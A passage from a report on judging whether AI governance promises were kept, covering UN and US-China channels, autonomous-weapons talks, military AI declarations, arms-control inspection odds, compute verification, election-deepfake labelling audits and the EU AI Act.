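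Two of the institutes behind the Seoul network also changed in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still existed and continued to work on testing models. An assessor should check each institute's duties as well as its existence, since a government can keep an institute open but change its work.

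### The United Nations and the US-China channel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

This makes the outputs unusually easy to score. The 2026 promise requires a meeting in Geneva and a report from the panel, and official records can show whether both happened. The New York meeting is "not yet due". The outcomes are harder to score. The resolution describes the panel's reports as policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive", so a government could ignore every finding without breaking any promise. To judge whether the panel had any influence, an assessor would have to look for laws or standards that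 cite its work and ask whether governments would have adopted them anyway.

The United States and China were due to hold their next exchange on AI by November 2026. This looks like a simple test, but "by November" could mean before the month began or before it ended. The more generous reading gives this:

> By 30 November 2026, officials of the two governments have held an exchange on AI, and both governments have confirmed its date.

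Confirmation from both governments matters because either one might describe a routine diplomatic conversation as the promised exchange. If either government doesn't confirm it, the verdict is "cannot be checked", because the exchange could have taken place in private.

Even a confirmed exchange would only be an output, because such a channel is meant to help the two governments deal with a dangerous AI incident before either misreads it. A year without incidents wouldn't test that. An assessor could learn more from a drill, by checking whether each side named a contact, how long the other took to reach that person, and whether they exchanged information that either could use.

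## Checking arms-control promises by deadline, declaration and inspection

Promises about weapons ought to be easier to judge than general pledges to cooperate, because arms control has long used fixed dates, formal declarations and inspections. For military AI, governments have so far relied on declarations, and the best-known deadline came from someone with no power to bind those governments.

That date concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked world leaders to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. Their appeal, which the ICRC published as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, urges leaders to "conclude such negotiations by 2026". Guterres repeated the date in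 May 2025, in a message the UN published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. They hold a Review Conference every five years, and the one that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 was the obvious occasion to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

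Negotiations on killer robots did not begin. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

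Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", in a statement quoted by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Nakamitsu was comparing the result with where the talks had stood before, while the ICRC was comparing it with what it had asked for. They agree about what happened. Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year, and the ICRC accepted that the effort could continue.

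### Deadline, direction and conduct

An assessor has to choose between these comparisons too, and the choice largely determines the verdict.

| What the assessor scores | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary-General's date | No treaty, and no agreement to negotiate one | Almost certain to be missed, but no state had promised to meet it |
| What the parties promised in 2023 | A report on the elements of an instrument, adopted by consensus | Met |
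| Direction of travel | Three successive mandates, each closer to a treaty text | Slow progress |
| Conduct of weapons users | Reports of use, with little proof of how far humans were involved | Cannot be checked |

The first row depends on the exact wording of the deadline. Nakamitsu takes "by 2026" to mean a finished treaty by the end of the year, while the Los Angeles Times describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations. On the second reading, someone could argue that governments half succeeded, since Thöni described the result as an agreement to "launch the elaboration" of an instrument. That argument fails because the original call was for a finished treaty.

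Guterres and Spoljaric could ask for a treaty, but only governments could commit to one, and they declined within weeks. In November 2023, the parties instead told their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The experts were to report to the 2026 Review Conference and finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained at the time, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, that this meant working until 2026 without negotiating a treaty. In March 2026, the chair of the expert group said that Guterres's deadline lay outside the talks' remit and would realistically be missed, ThePrint reports.

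The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair told a United Nations preparatory committee. The parties therefore did what they had promised, although they missed a date that they had only called preferable. They did not break a commitment to ban autonomous weapons by 2026. They deserve little credit, however, because the promise was modest and consensus weakened the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group removed from the text after objections from Russia, the United States and others. The deletions include references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers could test these properties, so the references would have been particularly useful to a future assessor.

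The mandates themselves have progressed. In 2021, the previous Review Conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days of meetings (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Two years later the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and they have now asked for the instrument itself.

Counts of supporters are a poorer guide to direction. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reported that more than 120 countries supported calls to negotiate a treaty. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, which it called a record. The counts must use different definitions of support, because 76 could not be a record if the earlier count of more than 120 had measured the same thing.

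Similar vote totals at the UN can hide a change in what states voted for. In December 2024, 166 states backed a General Assembly resolution that set up a round of consultations. In October 2026, 163 backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. The later text was stronger, although slightly fewer states backed it.

In a forum that works by consensus, whether the objectors have changed their minds matters more than any of these counts. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations in 2021, and three of the four still opposed binding rules in 2026. They accepted a stronger mandate this time but kept the right to reject whatever comes of it.

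How armies use autonomous weapons matters most to civilians and is the hardest thing to score. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026) called these weapons "already a reality". The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. But public information often doesn't establish how far humans took part in a given attack, according to an Anews explainer. The same drone could attack under remote control one day and independently the next, after only a software change. Investigators who recovered the wreckage might be unable to tell whether an operator had approved the strike.

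The new mandate at least allows a decidable test:

> By 31 December 2028, the expert group has adopted by consensus the text of an instrument on autonomous weapons and a recommendation on whether it should be legally binding.

A text without a recommendation would count as "partly met", and another extension without a text as "not met". A non-binding instrument could still meet the commitment, because the parties didn't promise a binding one. Campaigners had wanted a much more demanding commitment, a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains.

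### Counting signatures on military AI declarations

Some governments that oppose a treaty have signed declarations. The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. More summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

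| Declaration | Who joined | Conduct that would breach it | Who could see the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly sixty states by the end of 2024 | Using military AI without taking steps, such as legal reviews, to keep it within international law | The state's own defence ministry, unless it publishes its reviews |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About sixty states, including the United States but not China | Letting software decide to use a nuclear weapon | A few people in that state's nuclear command |
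| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Leaving no human responsible for an AI weapon | The armed force concerned, or a court that obtained its orders |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Two states | Letting software decide to use a nuclear weapon | A few people in the two nuclear commands |

Fewer states signed the statement at the latest REAIM summit than at the earlier ones. About sixty, including the United States and China, endorsed the statement at The Hague, and the total was similar in Seoul, but it fell to 35 in A Coruña, where neither the United States nor China signed. As at the Paris AI summit, which states are missing matters more than the total. Still, a state that doesn't sign may behave no worse than one that does, since signing required so little.

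The Political Declaration asks states to "take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to make sure they use military AI lawfully. Compliance with this is hard to check, because a state could skip the reviews, take some other step, and say that it had complied. Even a state that conducts reviews would usually keep them secret, so an outsider could confirm only that it has a review procedure. In January 2023, a month before the declaration, the US Defense Department updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems. The directive is evidence that the United States complied, but the declaration can't have caused it.

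To learn more than which states have signed, an assessor could ask each state to publish its review procedure and the number of systems it reviewed, changed and rejected in the past year. States never promised to publish these figures, so the assessor would mark a state that didn't as "cannot be checked". If a state reported fifty reviews and no changes, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the reviews were serious.

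The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the version that other states endorsed that November did not. The right verdict for that clause is "withdrawn or rewritten", even though similar wording returned in the Seoul blueprint the following year.

The US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons has the advantage that both governments announced it, but outsiders can't check compliance directly because they have no access to either country's command system. The Soviet Union put a partly automated nuclear launch system called Perimeter into service in the mid-1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. What counts as "human control" can also be unclear. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to give the final order, so even Perimeter might have met the requirement.

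The harder cases today probably involve a person who technically decides but has only a few minutes and relies on software for the warning, the assessment and the recommended response. Neither government has said whether that would count as human control. The statement therefore "cannot be checked", although an outsider could notice if either government publicly repudiated it.

### What New START made checkable

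New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, is an example of a checkable promise between rivals. It took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both sides agreed in advance to count each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the warhead total was partly a convention.

The checking worked in layers:

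1. Twice a year, each side gave the other a detailed account of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases.
2. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and the two sides notified each other when they moved or changed the covered weapons.
3. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them in ways that would defeat monitoring.
4. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight were at places with only non-deployed ones.

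At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it enough for the inspectors to count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A false declaration was risky because the hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose.

Suppose one in ten of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, and inspectors checked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only one in fifty missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would be 18%. Inspections are therefore better at catching large violations than small ones, which is tolerable when small violations would hardly change the military balance. The real odds were different because some visits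 were to bomber bases and each side also had satellites and spies.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and ended its data exchanges, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. Each side could still use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads on a missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

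An assessor's verdict on the promise to stay below 1,550 warheads would have moved from "met" towards "cannot be checked", even though the wording stayed the same and Russia's forces may have too. The evidence got worse in stages, so a single verdict on all fifteen years would hide how much better the early ones were documented. Russia's suspension of inspections and data exchanges was visible, and the United States declared it a violation. One benefit of detailed procedures is that a state that stops cooperating has to do so openly.

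### What a clean record is worth

Three years without a discovered violation could mean that a state complied or that it broke its promise without being caught. The more likely a violation was to be discovered, the more the record should reassure an assessor.

If the chance of catching a violator is the same each year, p, and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance that a violator goes undetected for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over three years, that chance is 73% if p = 0.1 and 12.5% if p = 0.5.

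To turn this into a level of suspicion, an assessor needs a starting estimate, s, of the probability that the state is cheating. Assuming for simplicity that an honest state always has a clean record, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

> suspicion after n clean years = s(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [s(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − s)]

Suppose s is 20%. Of every 1,000 states like this one, 200 cheat and 800 don't. With p = 0.1, about 146 of the cheaters still have clean records after three years, as do all 800 honest states, so suspicion falls to 146 ÷ 946, or about 15%. With p = 0.5, only 25 cheaters still have clean records, and suspicion falls to 25 ÷ 825, or 3%.

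| Chance of catching a violator each year | Suspicion after three clean years, starting from 20% | Clean years needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 78 |
| 10% | 15% | 15 |
| 50% | 3% | 3 |

When inspections are unlikely to detect a violation, finding nothing does little to settle disagreements about whether a government is cheating. Someone who initially put the probability of cheating at 60% would still put it at 52% after three clean years if inspections had a 10% chance of detecting cheating each year, but at 16% if they had a 50% chance. Good inspections are therefore worth negotiating over even when neither side expects to find anything, since they can bring a suspicious government and a trusting one closer to agreement.

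The formula can understate the probability of cheating when the chances of detection are not independent from year to year. Suppose inspectors have a 50% annual chance of catching cheating at declared sites but never visit undeclared ones, and half of all cheaters would use an undeclared site. Three years without a detection would then lower the estimated probability of cheating from 20% to only about 12%. No number of further years without a detection would bring it below 11%, because any remaining cheaters would be at sites nobody inspects. An assessor should therefore check where inspectors are allowed to go before counting their visits.

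False alarms also complicate the calculation, because they will sometimes make an honest state's record look bad. The calculation applies to failures that can go unnoticed, such as break-ins by AI agents. When failures always become public, the only uncertainty is how rare they are.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a clean record can mislead. Countries that joined promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

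The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians while it ran what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. The programme's laboratories and factories could plausibly make vaccines, which gave it a civilian cover that missile silos lack.

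An assessor who reviewed the Biological Weapons Convention in March 1978, three years after it took effect, would have found no confirmed Soviet violation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible, and outsiders couldn't investigate freely at the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

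Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and the defection. If the annual chance of exposure was 5%, the programme had about a 49% chance of going undetected that long. The 5% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance, but it shows that the Soviet Union didn't need extraordinary luck. An assessor who began by putting the chance of a secret programme at 20%, and assumed the same 5%, would have lowered that estimate to 11% by 1989, while the programme was still running.

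Sverdlovsk also shows that a violation can raise suspicion without being proved. Dozens of people died, and foreign intelligence agencies noticed, but governments still lacked proof that most others would accept. For a public verdict, p has to be the chance that evidence appears and remains convincing after the accused government has given its explanation. That can be much lower than the chance that someone becomes suspicious.

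This case shows that a large state programme can stay hidden for more than a decade when its buildings, equipment and staff all have a legitimate use. AI has the same problem, because a data centre used to train a weapons system looks much like one used to train a commercial chatbot. But one case can't show how often clean records are wrong, since many countries probably kept the same promise under the same weak rules.

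### What states could check about AI computing

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computing hardware because it is easier to count than software. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A hundred thousand of these chips need well over 100 megawatts of power, along with cooling equipment and grid connections. Satellites or electricity records could reveal a facility of that size, so it would be hard to build in secret.

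The proposals generally cover three kinds of claim. States could declare their large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. Devices on the chips or the network could record how much computing a facility did and whether thousands of chips had worked together on one job. Finally, a developer could keep sealed records of a training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that the records were genuine. Like the covers on New START's warheads, this last method is meant to let inspectors confirm a declaration without learning secrets.

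Such checks could help verify a promise not to train models above an agreed amount of computing, or to report every run above it. They would be much less useful for verifying the promises in the military declarations. Someone can copy a model in minutes, and a drone can run a small one on a single chip. Inspectors can't tell whether a soldier approved a strike or a general understood the software's advice by counting chips in data centres.

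Even for large training runs, a limit on computing could become less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. The amount that once indicated a dangerous model may later be enough to train a much more dangerous one, so states would have to keep revising the limit. The problem of undeclared sites also remains, since a cheater could spread its work across many small sites or use smuggled chips that appear on no register.

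No rival states have yet inspected each other's AI computing under such an agreement, so any value of p would be a guess. Two governments could improve that guess before signing by running trials at a test facility. One side would hide a known number of chips or run an undeclared training job, and the other side's inspectors would try to find what was hidden. If inspectors found 15 of 20 hidden jobs, both governments would have some basis for deciding how much three clean years should reassure them. The estimate of p would still be uncertain, and it would apply only to facilities that inspectors were allowed to enter.

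## Testing platforms' promises on information integrity

Anyone with an account can post an AI-made picture on Instagram and see whether the platform labels it, so promises about trustworthy information are some of the easiest AI commitments to test from outside. The best-known such promise is the accord on deceptive election content that technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, assessed the accord by asking the companies what they had done. Journalists have tested related promises by posting fakes and counting how many the platforms labeled.

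### What the Munich accord covers

Twenty-seven companies eventually signed the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). It covers only convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what candidates, election officials or other key figures look like, say or do, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. It doesn't cover research models, models sold mainly to businesses, or written text, so it doesn't apply to a network of AI-written fake news sites.

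The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024". The last column of the table shows the least a company could do to comply with a literal reading of the commitments.

| Step | Key wording | Least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Supporting the development" of tools to identify AI content; "working toward" marking it | Some work on watermarks or similar tools |
| Risk assessment | "Assessing models in scope" | An internal assessment of each covered model |
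| Detection | "Seeking to detect" deceptive content | A button for reporting suspected fakes |
| Response | "Seeking to appropriately address" what the company detects | A policy and some attempt to apply it |
| Cooperation | "Sharing best practices" | An exchange with other companies |
| Transparency | "Providing transparency to the public" | A published policy |
| Consultation | "Continuing to engage" with outside experts | The meetings the company already held |
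| Public awareness | "Supporting efforts" to educate people | Help for one media-literacy campaign |

A company could take all eight steps and still miss most of the fakes on its platform, because the accord sets no minimum rate for detecting or labelling them. The steps also expired at the end of 2024, so an audit of conduct in 2025 can't show a breach. Verified Voting (2026), an American election-security nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to recommit to the accord for future elections.

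### What the companies reported

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) uses three rounds of reports. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024, progress updates appeared on the accord's website that September, and in December the Brennan Center asked each company to describe its actions on every numbered commitment.

The replies that the Brennan Center (2025) published vary widely. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, answered the same day with a link to its latest election update. Arm, which designs computer chips, sent a paragraph on hardware for tracing where content came from. Amazon described its watermarks and safety tests at length without mentioning elections.

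The assessors rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. They also had a "not applicable" rating, which the White House study lacked, for promises that a company's products made irrelevant. For the final table, they took each company's best rating from the three rounds.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, reports covered about two thirds of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on several, but a substantial share of every company's ratings were "partly met".

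The weaknesses differed by type of promise:

- On detection, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific mechanism.
- On cooperation, Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group on content authenticity without saying what it had contributed.
- On public awareness, Google told Warner about its election information panels and its funding for media literacy and fact-checking, which earned "met". Its website update made only a general statement about media literacy and earned "partly met".
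- On transparency, many companies passed up the chance to post an update on the accord's own website.

Google's two ratings for one promise show how much the ratings depended on what companies wrote. In its method appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings were given because companies submitted no report. The rest were given because of gaps in submitted reports. Anthropic, for example, covered seven commitments in its letter to Warner and got "not met" for leaving out public education. "Cannot be checked" would be fairer in most of these cases, since the companies had promised the public transparency but not a reply to every letter.

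The assessment was strict in that a company generally had to report most of the accord's example actions to earn "met", although the accord presents many of them as options. But it was generous in accepting everything the companies wrote as true. The Brennan Center points out that the accord gave outsiders no way to audit the claims.

### Posting fakes and counting labels

Labelling tests don't depend on the companies' own accounts. Most of them involve Content Credentials, a standard for attaching signed data to a file to record how the file was made. An AI tool adds the data, and a platform can read it and show a label.

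For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried credentials recording its origin, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so viewers there couldn't trace the video.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a much larger test. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or 32.8%. Google and Meta often missed content made with their own tools.

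If the posts were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be:

> ± 1.96√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.328 and n = 516, the margin is 4.0 percentage points, which gives a range of about 29% to 37%.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

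AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms, sampled posts that already appeared in search results instead of making its own. In its sample, it found labels on about half of the synthetic imagery on TikTok and on 3 of the 13 synthetic posts on Instagram. This method counts labels that creators add themselves and comes closer to what users see, but the researchers have to decide which posts are AI-made.

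| Test | Posts | Labelled | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, eight platforms | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | ±23 points |
| Indicator, October 2025, five platforms | 516 | 169 | 32.8% | ±4.0 points |
| Indicator, March 2026, Instagram | 105 | 15 | 14.3% | ±6.7 points |
| AI Forensics, Instagram | 13 | 3 | 23% | ±23 points |

The formula doesn't work for the smallest samples. It gives The Washington Post's test a range of −10% to 35%, but the share of posts a platform labels can't be negative. A single video can still disprove a claim that a platform always keeps the credentials, but it can't show how often the platform fails.

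Even the larger samples give less precise results than their margins of error suggest, because the posts were not independent. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that each platform reads different kinds of data. In the March audit, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. If each company's tools supplied a third of the files, that mix alone would give both platforms a score of about 67%.

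LinkedIn's score could therefore have ranged from 0% on a test using only Meta's files to 100% on a test that excluded them. Posting ten times as many files from the same three companies would shrink the calculated margin of error without making the result more representative. An auditor would learn more by adding other AI tools, file types and upload devices, and by reporting each combination separately.

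The tests show that several platforms only "partly met" their commitments, though the verdict for each depends on what it had promised. The Washington Post notes that TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, so the unlabelled Sora clip counts against them. Meta and Pinterest had made that promise only for images. Instagram's 15 out of 105 is better evidence against Meta. These results also limit what the 92% average for watermarking in the White House study shows, since a company can have a good marking tool while platforms ignore the marks.

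Disclosure may be worse in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software and so benefits from alarming results. The company flagged about one in eleven of the files it examined, so it must have examined roughly 37,000. If its software wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary files, more than half of the 3,379 would be false alarms. Even then, only about one in 800 AI-made files would have carried a disclosure.

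Instagram has since put more of the responsibility on users. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the platform was pressing creators harder to label their AI-made images and videos. This may raise the share of labelled posts, but people who want to deceive voters are the least likely to cooperate.

### The EU's disinformation code

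The European Union has tried to back voluntary promises with legal checks. Its Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and a stronger version, under which signatories report regularly, followed in 2022. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks. Signing is still voluntary, but the law requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, which now cover the commitments they signed.

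Some companies reduced their commitments before the change. X left the code in 2023, and Google withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking in early 2025. Those abandoned commitments are classed as "withdrawn or rewritten", and the new audits won't cover them.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, evaluated reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on the first half of 2024. It compared them with its own research and experts' views, and found that the companies often described activities without showing that these activities had much effect. This went further than the Brennan Center's method, which took the companies' claims as given.

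EDMO's Irish branch later tested the platforms' conduct during Ireland's 2025 presidential election by reporting 85 items that its researchers believed broke the platforms' own rules. According to The Journal's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn didn't act on 77% of misinformation reported* (2026), the platforms took no action on 72 of them, which is 85%, not the 77% in the headline. The researchers may have misread the rules in some cases, but platform staff often couldn't explain their decisions when the two sides met. The test covered only platforms that had agreed to receive such reports, which excluded X.

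Unlike these outsiders, statutory auditors can demand a platform's internal data. They must give an opinion on each duty, and the platform must respond in writing to their recommendations. But platforms choose and pay their auditors, and in the first round of audits, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no opinion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. That round also came too early to cover the disinformation code. The audits can establish whether a platform followed its procedures, but they don't measure how much false information users saw or believed.

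### Labelling duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turns some labelling promises into law. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that the duties differ for providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use one.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output in a form that machines can read | Providers of systems launched from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
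| The same | Providers of systems launched earlier | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

Failing to mark output can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A hidden mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty, because people can't see it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes Commission guidelines under which deployers "cannot rely on" the provider's mark to meet that duty.

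A voluntary code gives companies one way to show that they comply. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not TikTok, xAI or Amazon. Companies that have not signed the code have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

A platform does not take on either duty merely by hosting someone else's post. If OpenAI marks an image and a social network ignores the mark, OpenAI may have complied fully even though users see no label. California has passed a law requiring large platforms to show users this kind of information, which covers the step where many of the labelling tests failed.

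By 4 December, the last group of providers had been under the marking duty for only two days, so it would be too early to judge the industry. An assessor could start by making a hundred files with each provider's tools and checking how many carry a readable mark. The assessor could then test whether the marks survive ordinary editing and whether the public can check them. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

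### Labels and beliefs

Labels are an output, and the outcome they should bring about is that fewer people believe something false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all deceptive clips carry a mark, a platform labels a third of the marked ones, 40% of viewers notice the label, and a quarter of those who notice change their minds. Of every 1,000 viewers who would otherwise have been fooled, the labels would help about 17. If the platform labelled every marked clip, they would help 50. The platform could therefore triple its score in an audit while most of these viewers were still fooled.

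Evidence on how people react to labels is mixed. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labels informed people that content was fake. Indicator notes that ordinary users struggle to interpret labels, and that people sometimes dismiss real images as synthetic. If users come to expect a label on every fake, patchy labelling may also lead them to trust fakes that don't have one.

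To measure a label's effect on belief, an assessor needs an experiment in which some people see a clip with the label and others see the same clip without it. With 1,000 people in each group, a fall in belief from 50% to 45% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. With 200 in each group, the margin would be almost 10 points, and the experiment could easily miss a fall that size. The result would apply only to that type of clip and label, and people may pay less attention to labels once they see them every day.

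### Why a quiet election proves little

The 2024 elections produced fewer AI fakes than many had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections collected worldwide by WIRED and judged that half were not deceptive. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral during that summer's British, French and European elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election.

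These counts are minimums, because convincing audio fakes and fakes in private messages are easy to miss. They also use different units, so they can't be added together.

Even a complete count wouldn't show that the accord worked. Campaigners may have had little use for deepfakes because, as the accord acknowledges, ordinary edited video can serve the same purpose. Voters may have distrusted what they saw, or journalists may have exposed fakes quickly. The best evidence that the accord had an effect would be deceptive content that a company stopped because of it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the November 2024 election. But some of those requests were probably harmless, and OpenAI had announced its restriction on such images in January 2024, a month before the accord was signed.

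Just Security reports that researchers found a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-generated disinformation before Germany's February 2025 election. The accord's steps had expired by then, and the accord had never covered written articles.

In Ireland that October, a fake video news report appeared to show the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing a few days before the vote. People quickly exposed it as a fake, and she won. But according to The Journal, they recognized it partly because the account that posted it had earlier shared less convincing AI videos. They would not have had that clue if the forger had been more careful.

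## Measuring whether limits on concentration have held

OpenAI has pledged to avoid helping anyone unduly concentrate power, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has promised to keep Hugging Face open to its own rivals after it buys the platform. Before measuring compliance with such promises, an assessor has to establish whether each one limits a company's market share, control over a company, or influence over government.

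Market share is the easiest measure of concentration to check every year, because there are records of sales and equipment. An assessor can also check yearly who controls a company by finding out who holds the votes and appoints the board, although a large customer or lender may have influence that doesn't appear in the share register.

Political power has no accepted yearly measure. Researchers can count lobbying money, donations and meetings, but these counts don't show what a company got in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump on a trip to China, and Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock. Yet the Justice Department has continued a long investigation of Nvidia under Trump, and NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports no indication that Trump is involved in it. Outsiders can document such access,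 but they can't tell from it whether any decision changed.

### The concentration index

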